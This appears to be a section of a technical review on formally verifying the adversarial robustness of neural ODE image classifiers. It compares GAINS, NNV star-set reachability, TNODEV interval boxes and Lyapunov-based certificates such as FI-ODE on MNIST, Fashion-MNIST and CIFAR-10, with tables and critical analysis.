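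This fits the one-dimensional example above, where intervals along the nominal path already covered all true outputs. With a larger sample of four trajectories, however, always including the nominal one lowered certified accuracy at 0.1 from 62.2% to 59.2%. Differences of this size are hard to interpret when the standard deviations are between one and three points. The comparisons also used the same 1,000 test images as the main results, so choosing the best setting this way may make the Fashion-MNIST results slightly optimistic.

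### Certified accuracy on digits and clothing

The small classifier described earlier has 45,866 parameters, with 26,464 in the two convolutions before the ODE block and 19,072 in g. Zeqiri and colleagues trained each version three times and evaluated it on the first 1,000 test images, using a single consumer graphics card. For comparison, they trained the same network for 100 epochs on either clean images or images from a 10-step PGD attack. The evaluation attack takes 200 steps.

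The table gives average accuracies on MNIST in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.15 | Certified, ε = 0.15 | PGD, ε = 0.2 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.11 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| GAINS, radius 0.11 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 84.0 | 47.2 | 21.4 | 0.2 |
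| GAINS, radius 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 79.7 |

With a training radius of 0.22, the classifier is provably correct on 79.7% of images even when every pixel can change by 0.2. The standard deviation over the three runs is 3.4 points. The limited number of test images adds a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Within the training radius, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack, so the true robust accuracy is known quite precisely. For the classifier trained at radius 0.22 and tested at 0.1, 13.2% of images have no certificate. The classifier gets 8.2% wrong without any perturbation, and PGD finds adversarial versions of another 3.3%. The remaining 1.7% are undecided, because PGD finds no adversarial version and they can't be certified. At a radius of 0.2, the undecided share is 4.8%.

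Certified accuracy falls quickly beyond the training radius. The classifier trained at 0.11 has 89.0% certified accuracy at 0.1, the best result at that radius, but only 47.2% at 0.15 and 0.2% at 0.2. At 0.15 the network still classifies 84.0% of images correctly under PGD attack, so the drop there may be due mainly to loose bounds. At 0.2 its accuracy under attack is only 21.4%, compared with 59.4% for adversarial training at the same radius. Certified training therefore did not make the network more robust to perturbations larger than those it was trained for.

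A larger training radius also lowers clean accuracy, from 95.5% to 91.8%. A classifier trained with GAINS at radius 0.22 misclassifies 8.2% of digits, nearly seven times the 1.2% misclassified after ordinary training. This is a large loss of accuracy for a dataset as easy as MNIST.

The pattern is the same on Fashion-MNIST, but accuracies are lower. The certified accuracy at 0.1 in the last row comes from the ablations, which used the same setting.

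| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.15 | Certified, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.11 | 80.9 | 70.2 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| GAINS, radius 0.11 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| GAINS, radius 0.16 | 71.5 | 64.0 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 |

Here adversarial training already costs 7.7 points of clean accuracy, and GAINS training at the same radius costs another 5.8.

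On CIFAR-10, Zeqiri and colleagues trained and tested a classifier at a radius of 0.001. It had 60.8% clean accuracy, 57.6% accuracy under PGD and 57.1% certified accuracy. They present this as evidence that GAINS scales to CIFAR-10. The result shows that the bounds can handle colour photographs, but the radius is extremely small. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, so no other image stored this way lies within the certified region. The radius of 8/255 common in work on ordinary networks is about 31 times as large.

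### Robust under attack but never certified

The adversarially trained MNIST classifier withstands PGD at a radius of 0.1 on 95.4% of images, yet GAINS certifies none. The cause could be either the network or the bounds.

Loose bounds probably cause most of the gap. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of interval bounds on ordinary convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. At training radii of 2/255 and 8/255, adversarially trained networks had a tightness of 0.001 and 0.007, so the interval bounds were about 1,000 and 140 times as wide as necessary. Networks trained on interval bounds had a tightness of 0.803 and 0.977. These measurements used regions around each image small enough that no ReLU switches on or off, so all the looseness comes from the linear layers, where interval arithmetic does not account for cancellation between positive and negative contributions. The same missed cancellation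 gives a tightness of about 0.012 in the earlier example of four Euler steps with g(z) = −z.

Adversarial training uses only the loss at individual images, so the width of the bounds doesn't affect it. Linear bounds track some of the cancellation, but evidently not enough for this classifier. The classifier's solver adds to the problem because small perturbations change its steps on almost every image, so the graph has to cover several trajectories even before loose bounds add more.

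A network with poor interval bounds can still be robust. COLT, a certified training method that uses tighter bounds than intervals, produced CIFAR-10 networks with a tightness of only 0.009 at a radius of 2/255, yet a more precise verifier certified 60.7% of test images. No verifier of comparable precision exists for neural ODEs with adaptive solvers, so it is unknown how many of the 95.4% are safe.

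The adversarially trained model could also be less robust than it appears. Huang and colleagues showed that an adaptive solver can cause PGD to miss adversarial images, and Zeqiri and colleagues did not run a gradient-free attack such as SPSA on the images' predicted classes. The GAINS-trained classifiers provide a partial check. For the one trained at radius 0.22 and tested at 0.1, PGD can have missed adversarial images for at most 1.7% of the test set, so using the CAS is not enough by itself to make PGD fail. But that classifier's solver steps are also less sensitive to perturbations, so PGD may work less well on the adversarially trained model.

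### Why narrow bounds cost accuracy

Training on interval bounds restricts what the network can compute. Mao and colleagues worked out the restriction for two linear layers. The interval bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden layer contribute with the same sign, so that none cancel. If the input and output both have d dimensions and no weights are zero, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix free. For d = 32, that is 63 of 1,024. Trained networks need not satisfy the condition exactly, but the closer they come to it, the less freedom they have to fit the data.

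In an ODE block, interval arithmetic treats the state and the correction added to it as unrelated, so the box never shrinks at a solver step, even if the real flow contracts. Training therefore favours a g that hardly varies over the box. In a contractive flow, g has to vary with the state to pull nearby states together, but interval bounds count this variation as extra width. Training on these bounds thus works against the contraction that SODEF and similar defences try to produce. Any reduction of the perturbation has to come from the other layers, mainly the two convolutions in front of the ODE block.

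### Comparison with TisODE

Zeqiri and colleagues also ran their 200-step PGD attack on a TisODE, a network trained with a penalty on how far its state moves after time T. They used a model that Yan and colleagues had trained and published.

| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.15 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TisODE | 99.3 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 55.5 |
| GAINS, radius 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 84.5 |

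Under attack, TisODE is more accurate than the GAINS classifiers at a radius of 0.1 and much less accurate at 0.2. At 0.15 and 0.2, the ranking does not depend on how strong the attack is, because the GAINS classifiers' certified accuracy (83.7% and 79.7%) is higher than TisODE's accuracy under attack. At 0.1, their certified accuracy is 86.8%, below TisODE's 93.1% under attack, so it is unclear which is more robust.

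The comparison is weaker evidence about the two methods in general. It uses a single pre-trained TisODE, while the numbers for GAINS are averages over three networks. The TisODE has 141,130 parameters, about three times as many as the GAINS classifier. Yan and colleagues trained it on clean images and copies with random noise, while the GAINS classifier was trained on bounds for a radius of 0.22. The adversarially trained classifier from the MNIST table, with the small architecture and a training radius of 0.11, had 95.4%, 88.3% and 59.4% accuracy under the same attack. It beat the TisODE at all three radii but also lost a large part of its accuracy at 0.2. The steep drop may therefore be due more to training for small perturbations, or for none, than to the TisODE design.

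Yan and colleagues themselves reported 67.4% for TisODE under PGD at 0.2, about 12 points more than Zeqiri and colleagues measured. The difference could come from a stronger attack, the particular model, or the choice of test images. Yan and colleagues reached 88.8% by combining TisODE with random changes to the input. This is higher than the GAINS classifier's 84.5%, but it comes with no certificate, and an attacker can average over the random changes.

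### Forecasting and later work

Zeqiri and colleagues also trained forecasting models on PhysioNet, which contains measurements from 8,000 intensive-care patients. They counted a forecast as robust if no allowed perturbation could raise its error by more than 10% plus 0.01. For forecasts at least 24 hours ahead, training with GAINS at a radius of 0.1 raised the share of forecasts certified as robust at that radius from 0% to 68.0%. The average error on unperturbed data rose only from 0.512 to 0.515.

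All published accuracies for GAINS come from the team that developed it. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zeqiri, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, first presented the method. With the full paper, Zeqiri and colleagues released their code and the trained networks for all three runs, so others can recompute the certificates without repeating the training. No other group appears to have published a replication or extended the training procedure. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) lists nine earlier tools and techniques for verifying neural ODEs, but not GAINS. Most of the listed tools analyse the continuous flow instead of the solver's steps.

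## Verifying the continuous flow of MNIST classifiers

A verifier can also leave out the solver and bound the exact solution z(T) of the differential equation, so step sizes no longer matter. It encloses all the states that a set of inputs can reach at time T. This is called reachability analysis, and control engineers had tools for it long before neural ODEs existed.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) applied reachability analysis to image classifiers in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. Their program, NNVODE, extends NNV, a MATLAB toolbox for verifying neural networks, and later became part of NNV 2.0. It analyzes a classifier layer by layer, using methods for neural networks on convolutions, ReLUs and fully connected layers, and methods for differential equations on ODE blocks. Each layer's output set is the next layer's input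 set.

### Star sets

NNVODE describes these sets as star sets. By the definition that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, give for the toolbox's latest version, a star set contains all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q,

where c is the centre, the vectors vᵢ are directions called generators, and P and q set linear limits on the coefficients α. For an MNIST image with an L-infinity radius of ε, c is the image itself, each of the 784 generators changes one pixel, and the limits are −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε.

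A linear layer Wx + b turns a star set into another star set exactly. The new centre is Wc + b, the new generators are Wvᵢ, and the limits stay the same. All output neurons share the same coefficients, so the star set preserves information about how they depend on the same pixels, which interval bounds lose. Convolutions and average pooling also have the form Wx + b, as does batch normalisation after training, when it rescales each channel by fixed numbers.

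An unstable ReLU bends the set, so the result is no longer a single star set. NNVODE has an exact mode that splits the set in two at each unstable ReLU, but the number of pieces can double every time. The MNIST experiments used an approximate mode instead. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, it adds a new coefficient β for the output, with the limits

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Star sets use the same upper line as linear bound propagation but keep both lower limits instead of a single lower line. With star sets, however, finding the smallest difference between two logits requires solving a linear program with one variable for each perturbed pixel and each unstable ReLU.

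### A linear ODE block is one matrix

In all of the MNIST models that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified, the ODE block has linear dynamics, dz/dt = Az + b. This equation has a closed-form solution,

z(T) = Mz(0) + d, with M = e^(AT) = I + AT + (AT)²/2 + …

The matrix M is a matrix exponential, and the vector d is the contribution from b. The TNODEV paper by Sayed and colleagues shows how to compute both at once. Appending a constant 1 to the state makes b an extra column of A, with a row of zeros below because the 1 never changes. The exponential of T times this larger matrix has M in its upper left block and d in its last column.

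The map Mz + d transforms a star set exactly, as any linear layer does, so the only approximation in the classifier comes from the ReLUs before the ODE block.

The same fact limits what these experiments show about neural ODEs. In every model, a linear output layer directly follows the ODE block, so the two merge into a single matrix. Each classifier therefore computes the same function as an ordinary feed-forward network, and any verifier for ReLU networks could check it in that form.

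Nonlinear blocks are much harder, and NNVODE handles them by calling CORA, a reachability library that uses zonotopes, which are star sets whose only limits are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. CORA advances the set in small time steps and enlarges it to cover the error of approximating g. On models of a damped oscillator with two, three and four state variables, the fastest of four such methods took 34, 146 and 441 seconds. The other three did not finish within two hours on the four-variable model. The ODE blocks in the convolutional MNIST models have at least 676 variables, which probably explains why Manzanas Lopez and colleagues made them linear. Their framework also assumes smooth activation functions in g, which rules out the ReLU dynamics in Zeqiri and colleagues' classifier.

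### Six classifiers and their certificates

Three of the models (FNODE) have only fully connected layers around the ODE block, and three (CNODE) have two convolutions in front of it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues randomly chose 50 test images for each perturbation. In one set of tests, every pixel could change by up to 0.5, 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. In another, only 80 pixels could change, by up to 2.55, 12.75 or 25.5. The table shows the percentage of images certified as robust in four of the six settings.

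| Model | ODE states | Clean accuracy (%) | All pixels, 0.5/255 | All pixels, 1/255 | All pixels, 2/255 | 80 pixels, 25.5/255 | Seconds per image at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE small | 10 | 96.95 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0.12 |
| FNODE medium | 16 | 97.72 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 0.21 |
| FNODE large | 16 | 97.57 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 0.50 |
| CNODE small | 676 | 97.06 | 98 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 17.6 |
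| CNODE medium | 1,690 | 98.11 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 294 |
| CNODE large | 2,704 | 96.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,736 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call a classifier robust at an image if the predicted class stays the same, even if it is wrong, so these percentages are not quite certified accuracies. At 97% accuracy, one or two of 50 random images would be misclassified before any perturbation. The samples are also small. Even certifying all 50 of 50 images is compatible with a true share as low as about 94%.

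These percentages are far better than those for GAINS, but they are for far smaller radii. A radius of 2/255 is about one thirteenth of 0.1, the smallest radius in the MNIST results for GAINS. A radius of 0.5/255 is about one fiftieth of 0.1. It is less than one grey level, like the radius in the CIFAR-10 test of GAINS. These models were also not trained for certification, so they would probably do badly at 0.1, where PGD changed most predictions of Zeqiri and colleagues' normally trained classifier.

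The last test allows changes of 0.1 (25.5/255), but only to about a tenth of the pixels. The largest allowed change has an L2 length of 0.89, compared with 2.8 when all pixels can change. A certificate for one fixed set of 80 pixels also doesn't cover changes to a different set of 80.

Running time is the other limit. The large convolutional model took 29 minutes per image at 2/255, so the 1,000 images in the GAINS evaluation would take about 20 days on the same desktop computer. The medium model took 176 seconds per image with all pixels perturbed by 0.5/255, but only 21 seconds with 80 pixels perturbed by 2.55/255, because the star set starts with a tenth as many generators. Raising the perturbation of those 80 pixels to 25.5/255 increased the time to 182 seconds, presumably because more ReLUs became unstable and each added a coefficient.

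Tumlin and colleagues describe a mode of NNV3 that avoids this computational burden by running the network on sampled inputs and deriving a statistical guarantee from the outputs. Its running time depends only on how long the network takes to run, but it doesn't prove robustness. The guarantee holds with a stated probability and doesn't cover every perturbation.

### Boxes instead of star sets

TNODEV, released in June 2026, uses boxes, which are faster to compute but less precise. For a general ODE block with n variables, it first bounds the entries of the Jacobian over all states the flow can reach. It then uses these bounds to build a system of 2n equations whose single solution tracks the lower and upper corners of a box that contains the flow. If the box is too wide for a proof, TNODEV can split the input set in two along one coordinate and try to verify each half separately.

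Sayed and colleagues tried this general method on the small and medium CNODE models for MNIST. With all pixels perturbed, it certified no image within their time limit. It certified individual images only when a single pixel could change, and then took about 26 minutes per image. They blame the wrapping effect, since every variable in these blocks influences many others.

They therefore used the matrix exponential for the comparison with NNV 2.0 as well and passed the box through Mz + d by interval bound propagation. NNV 2.0 handled the convolutions and the output layer in both pipelines, so only the treatment of the ODE block differed. The next table shows the results for the first 50 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.5/255.

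| Classifier | Method | Certified images (of 50) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE small | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
| CNODE small | TNODEV, tight mode | 29 | 22.97 |
| CNODE small | TNODEV, fast mode | 29 | 2.20 |
| CNODE medium | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
| CNODE medium | TNODEV, tight mode | 30 | 35.87 |
| CNODE medium | TNODEV, fast mode | 30 | 0.83 |

The fast mode was about 5 times as fast as NNV 2.0 on the small model and 200 times as fast on the medium one, but it certified 20 fewer images on each. The two modes differ in how they convert the star set into a box before the ODE block. The tight mode solves linear programs to find the exact range of each coordinate, while the fast mode ignores the limits that the ReLUs added. Both modes certified the same number of images, so the tighter box did not help.

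The loss comes from the box itself, even when it is the smallest one that contains every reachable state. For example, the system dz₁/dt = −z₂, dz₂/dt = z₁ rotates the plane. If both coordinates start anywhere between −1 and 1, the initial states form a square, which has turned by 45 degrees at T = π/4 and stands on one corner. If the margin between two logits is z₁ + z₂ + 2, the prediction is safe, because z₁ + z₂ is at least −1.41 on the turned square and the margin is therefore at least 0.59. But the smallest box around the turned square lets each coordinate range from −1.41 to 1.41. At its corner (−1.41, −1.41) the margin is −0.83, so the proof fails even though no input reaches that corner.

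A star set represents the rotated square itself. In the classifiers, the corresponding shape is a polytope (a solid with flat faces) in 676 or 1,690 dimensions, and its bounding box has vastly more unreachable corners than the square's. On representative images, Sayed and colleagues found that the total width of the box grew by a factor of about 7 across the ODE block in the small model and about 8 in the medium one.

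The pipeline discards information both before and after the linear ODE block, although they attribute the whole gap to the block itself. Before the block, the conversion to a box treats the features as independent, even though they all depend on the same pixels. After the block, the conversion discards the shape that M produces. The second loss can be avoided here by multiplying the output weights by M and applying the product to the box that enters the block. In the rotation example, the margin in terms of the starting values is 1.41·z₁(0) + 2, and the box of starting values gives the correct minimum of 0.59.

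The box method also certifies very few images at slightly larger radii. At 1/255, TNODEV certified one image of 50 on each model. Sayed and colleagues quote 49 and 50 certified images for NNV 2.0 at that radius, though the original paper reports 96%, or 48 images, for the small model.

Sayed and colleagues switched off TNODEV's input splitting for these results because NNV 2.0 has no equivalent, and they leave splitting the image region to future work. Splitting is unlikely to help much when every pixel can change, since halving each pixel's range once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. For a control problem with only 12 variables, TNODEV needed 1,019 boxes when it always split the widest coordinate, and 32 when it took the Jacobian into account.

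### Plankton images

*Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) describes a planned application in which an underwater vehicle photographs particles in the water and a neural ODE distinguishes copepods, which are small crustaceans, from air bubbles. In *Robustness Verification of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle-based Plankton Classifier*, Sayed, Meyer and colleagues (2026) built a neural ODE classifier for images from the SilCam particle camera. They report using reachability analysis to formally verify its robustness against environmental perturbations. They propose using the verifier to filter ambiguous images automatically, so that marine biologists would have fewer classifications to check by hand. Such a filter tests only whether a prediction is stable, so it would still pass a bubble that the classifier consistently misclassifies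 as a copepod.

### Carrying a certificate between a residual network and the flow

Verifiers for residual networks are more mature than those for continuous flows, so it would be useful to verify a residual network and transfer the result to the flow. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) gives a way to do this for a neural ODE dz/dt = g(z) that runs from time 0 to 1. The corresponding residual network has one block, which maps u to u + g(u), a single Euler step of size 1.

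Taylor's theorem gives the difference between the two outputs:

z(1) = u + g(u) + ½·g′(z(s))·g(z(s)),

where g′ is the Jacobian and s is some unknown time between 0 and 1. In several dimensions, s can differ from one coordinate to the next. The method doesn't need to know s, because it bounds the last term over every state that the flow can pass through:

1. Enclose all states that the neural ODE reaches at any time from 0 to 1, called the reachable tube.
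2. Bound ½·g′(z)·g(z) over this tube. The result is a set E of possible errors.
3. Bound the output of the residual network.
4. Add E to that output set. The sum contains every output of the neural ODE.

Adding the errors in E, with their signs reversed, to a bound on the neural ODE's output gives a bound on the residual network's output. A classifier's certificate carries over from the residual network to the neural ODE if the residual network's margin stays positive after adding the error in E that reduces it most.

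For example, let g(z) = −z, with inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. The residual network outputs u − u = 0 for every input. The flow multiplies each input by about 0.37, so the tube runs from 0.331 to 1.1. The error term is z/2, which lies between 0.166 and 0.55 on the tube. Adding it to 0 bounds the flow's output by [0.166, 0.55], while the true range is [0.331, 0.405].

The example also shows that transferring a certificate from the residual network to the neural ODE saves little work. The method's first step already requires a reachability analysis of the neural ODE, and the last slice of the resulting tube, at time 1, bounds the output directly. Transferring a certificate from the neural ODE to the residual network is more useful, because one analysis then covers both models.

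Sayed and colleagues tested the method on a neural ODE with five variables, not on images. No coordinate of the error exceeded 0.064. An earlier bound multiplies the largest error by (e^L − 1)/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of g. With L = 3.62, this factor is about 10, so the earlier bound is 0.64. The new error set was about 16 million times smaller by volume. Much of this reduction comes from having five dimensions, since a tenfold reduction in each already makes the volume 100,000 times smaller. The safety proof succeeded in both directions with the new bound and would have failed with the old one.

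The derivation assumes that g is smooth and doesn't depend on t, so it doesn't cover the MNIST classifier that GAINS certifies, which has both ReLUs and a time-dependent g. Sayed and colleagues say that ReLUs could be included in principle because the derivation needs only bounded derivatives, but they leave ReLUs, time-dependent g and networks with several residual blocks to later work.

### Flow certificates and solver certificates

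A GAINS certificate covers the computation that the deployed solver performs, including its choice of steps. NNV 2.0 and TNODEV certify the exact flow, which a deployed classifier usually only approximates, so the classifier can predict a different class from the certified one. For example, let dz/dt = −z, with inputs z(0) between 0.99 and 1.01, and suppose the predicted class changes when z(1) falls below 0.34. The exact z(1) is at least 0.364, so a certificate that the flow keeps the same class over this range is correct. But a solver that takes four Euler steps of 1/4 multiplies the input by 0.316 and returns at most 0.320, so the deployed classifier predicts the other class for every input in the range.

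A flow certificate extends to the deployed classifier if the solver's error also has a proven bound η over the whole input region, as in the earlier condition on the logit gap. The error set E provides such a bound for a solver that takes one Euler step. For the linear MNIST models, it is simpler to deploy the matrix M in place of a solver, which makes the deployed function the same as the certified one, apart from rounding.

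Flow certificates have an advantage when the solver may change, because they stay valid and only η must be recomputed. But a flow certificate is only as rigorous as the tool that produced it. TNODEV's general method, for example, solves its system of 2n equations with an ordinary numerical solver, whose error also needs a bound.

Neither kind of certificate automatically covers floating-point rounding. NNV3 partly addresses this by treating rounded weights as weights that vary within small intervals. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on an ordinary fully connected MNIST network. When one layer's weights could vary by as much as 8-bit rounding would change them, NNV3 proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. This works for fully connected and convolutional layers, but it covers only the stored weights, and NNV3 does not yet model rounding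 during fixed-point calculations.

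## Certificates from Lyapunov functions

GAINS and the reachability tools follow a set of states through time, and their bounds tend to widen as they do. A Lyapunov function can avoid this widening. It is a function V of the state that never increases along the flow, so a state that enters one of its sublevel sets (all states where V is at most some fixed value) cannot leave. If every state in that set gives the correct prediction, one only has to check that the flow never points out of the set at its edge, which doesn't require solving the differential equation.

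### The classification loss as a Lyapunov function

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, took V to be the cross-entropy loss of the current state. Their training pushes the dynamics towards

dV/dt ≤ −κV,

where κ is a positive constant. If this holds everywhere, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). One version of the training picks random states and times and penalises max(0, dV/dt + κV) at each. It evaluates g only at those points, so training needs no ODE solver.

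The same inequality gives a robustness theorem. Suppose changing the image by up to ε can raise the rate of V by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Then dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε, and after one unit of time

V(1) ≤ e^(−κ)·V(0) + (Lε/κ)·(1 − e^(−κ)).

The prediction is correct if V(1) is below ln 2, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. For example, if ten classes start with equal probabilities, V(0) is ln 10, or 2.30. With κ = 2, the guarantee holds if Lε is below about 0.88.

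Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues computed no certificates with this theorem. The theorem requires the inequality to hold at every state for the image being certified, while training only lowers the penalty at sampled states for training images. It also requires a small L, which they did not enforce. They measured accuracy under PGD instead. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the same neural ODE had 24.3% accuracy with standard training and 41.0% with theirs. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 23.6% accuracy in this test, which is high for a network without adversarial training and suggests that the attack was weak.

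### A classifier whose state is a list of class scores

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a certificate for individual images. (Yujia Huang, the first author, is not the Huang whose study linked the robustness of neural ODEs to gradient masking.) FI stands for forward invariance, meaning that a state inside a set stays there at all later times.

Their classifier differs from the earlier ones in where the image enters. The state z has one entry per class. The entries are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like probabilities, and the largest entry at time T gives the prediction. Every image starts from the same state, in which all ten entries are 0.1. The image x instead enters as a fixed parameter of the dynamics:

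dz/dt = g(z, x).

A perturbation therefore leaves the starting state alone and changes the flow itself. For an image whose correct class is c, Huang and colleagues define

V(z) = 1 − (z_c − max z_i), with the maximum over all i ≠ c.

V is 0 when class c has the whole score, below 1 whenever the prediction is correct, and 1 on the decision boundary, where class c ties with the best other class. If V decreases at every point of the decision boundary, no state can leave the correct region. This requirement is weaker than LyaNet's because V can increase or decrease inside the region.

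### The condition for a perturbed image

At a boundary point where class c ties with class j, the rate of V is

dV/dt = g_j(z, x) − g_c(z, x).

If several classes tie with c, the condition has to hold for each of them. Now replace x with x + δ, where δ has L2 length at most ε, and keep z the same. Let L_g be the Lipschitz constant of g with respect to the image, so that g changes by at most L_g·ε. The difference between two entries of a vector can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in the vector. This factor √2 is L_V, the Lipschitz constant of V. The rate of V therefore rises by at most ε·L_V·L_g, and it stays at or below zero for every perturbed image if the original image satisfies

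dV/dt ≤ −ε·L_V·L_g at every point of the decision boundary.

Huang and colleagues build g so that L_g = 1. For their CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141 (36/255), the required rate is then −0.141 × 1.414, or about −0.2. For MNIST, the rate is −0.14 at a radius of 0.1 and −0.28 at 0.2.

Unlike Grönwall's inequality, the condition contains neither T nor a factor like e^(LT). The perturbed trajectory may end far from the original one, as long as it stays on the correct side of the boundary.

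### Why the answer is correct at time T

Invariance alone does not guarantee a correct prediction, because a state that starts outside the correct region might not reach it by time T. The choice of starting state removes this problem. With all entries equal, the start lies on the decision boundary of every class at once. The condition applies there too, so V begins to fall immediately, the state enters the correct region, and it cannot come back out. The prediction is correct at every T above zero. (A perturbation of length exactly ε could in principle leave the state on the boundary, in a tie, but any shorter one cannot.)

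This argument makes the differential equation look less important, because one evaluation of g gives the same prediction as the whole flow for any certified image. The class with the largest entry of g at the start is the class that the state enters and never leaves. A simpler classifier could skip the ODE and output the class with the largest entry of g(z(0), x). Certifying it would require checking the condition only at the start, which is the usual margin test for discrete networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Every image that passes the test on the whole boundary also passes it at the start, so the simpler classifier's certified accuracy would be at least as high. Huang and colleagues do not include this classifier among their baselines.

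As with the other flow certificates, the proof applies to the exact solution, while the commands in the public *FI-ODE* repository use an ordinary adaptive Dormand–Prince solver with a tolerance of 0.001. The training command uses T = 1, but the command for testing under attack uses T = 0.1. This difference does not affect predictions for certified images, but it could affect predictions for others.

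### Keeping g smooth and the scores valid

The factor L_g = 1 comes from orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices preserve the length of a vector. An encoder e with four orthogonal convolutions and three orthogonal linear layers processes the image once. The raw dynamics are

ĝ(z, x) = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁z + e(x)) + b₂) + b₃,

with orthogonal matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors either, so a change of length ε in the image changes ĝ by at most ε.

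Nothing in ĝ keeps the scores valid. At every state, Huang and colleagues therefore replace ĝ with the closest vector g that satisfies

- Σ g_i = 0, so the scores still add up to 1,
- g_i ≥ −α(z_i), with α(s) = 100·(e^(0.02s) − 1), so no score falls below zero.

To find this vector, the program adds the same number to every entry of ĝ, then raises any entry below its lower limit to that limit. It uses binary search to find the number that makes the resulting entries sum to zero. At a fixed state, this projection cannot increase the distance between two vectors, so L_g remains 1.

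The projection also limits how fast V can fall. Since α(s) is close to 2s, the runner-up j can lose score at a rate of at most about 2z_j. Class c can gain score only as fast as all the other classes lose it, which is at most about 2(1 − z_c). Together these limits give a dV/dt of at least about −2V. On the boundary V falls at a rate of at most about 2, so no image can have a certified L2 radius much above 1.41, however well the network is trained.

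### Training near the boundary

The training loss is LyaNet's penalty with the new V, averaged over images and sampled states:

max(0, dV/dt + κV).

Huang and colleagues describe κV as ε·L_V·L_g·V, which equals the required rate on the boundary, but they also give κ = 2, the value used in the repository's training command. With κ = 2, the loss reaches zero only if V falls about as fast as the projection allows. At a radius of 0.141, this is ten times the required rate, so the loss continues to reward a larger margin well after the condition holds.

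The choice of states matters because a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot fit all of them well. LyaNet samples states uniformly. Huang and colleagues do the same for the first 10 epochs, with 512 states per image, and then shift the samples into the correct region over the next 50 epochs. States deep in the wrong region do not affect the certificate, so the network can stop fitting them.

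### Covering the boundary with 41 million points

For certification, Huang and colleagues replace the random samples with a grid that covers the whole decision boundary. They choose an even number N and list all ways to split N units among the classes so that class c ties for the most. Dividing each split by N gives a state in the grid. They prove that every boundary point has a grid point within 1/N of it in each coordinate, except for a few easily avoided combinations of N and the number of classes.

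Lipschitz bounds extend the guarantee to boundary points between grid points. With ten classes and N = 40, a boundary point is at most √10/40, or 0.079, from a grid point. If g also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state, the rate of V differs by at most √2 × 0.079 = 0.11 between the two points. On CIFAR-10, a rate of at most −0.31 at every grid point therefore guarantees a rate of at most −0.2 on the whole boundary.

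The alternative is to compute bounds with CROWN over a small box around each grid point. CROWN cannot handle the projection, so Huang and colleagues derived interval bounds for that step. To find the largest possible g_i, for instance, they set ĝ_i to its upper bound and all the other entries to their lower bounds. The next table compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10. The required rates follow from the calculation above.

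| Method | N | Grid points | Required rate at grid points | Seconds | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bounds | 20 | 367,000 | −0.42 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Lipschitz bounds | 30 | 5.5 million | −0.35 | 1.37 | 27.40 |
| Lipschitz bounds | 40 | 41.3 million | −0.31 | 2.8 | 33.46 |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | varies | 240 | 42.27 |

The CROWN result is also better supported, because the interval bounds used with CROWN account for the projection directly. Huang and colleagues attribute the constant of 1 with respect to the state to the orthogonal layers, but the projection also depends on the state. Where the projection's lower limit is active, the output follows −α(z_i), whose slope is about −2, so the orthogonal layers alone do not guarantee a constant of 1.

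The times are presumably per image, since no graphics card could evaluate 41 million states for each of 10,000 images in 2.8 seconds. At 240 seconds per image, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 28 days on one card. The grid covers only the boundary, and a grid of the same density over all valid states would have about 2 billion points. Even on the boundary, the number of points grows so quickly with the number of classes that a grid for 100 classes is infeasible.

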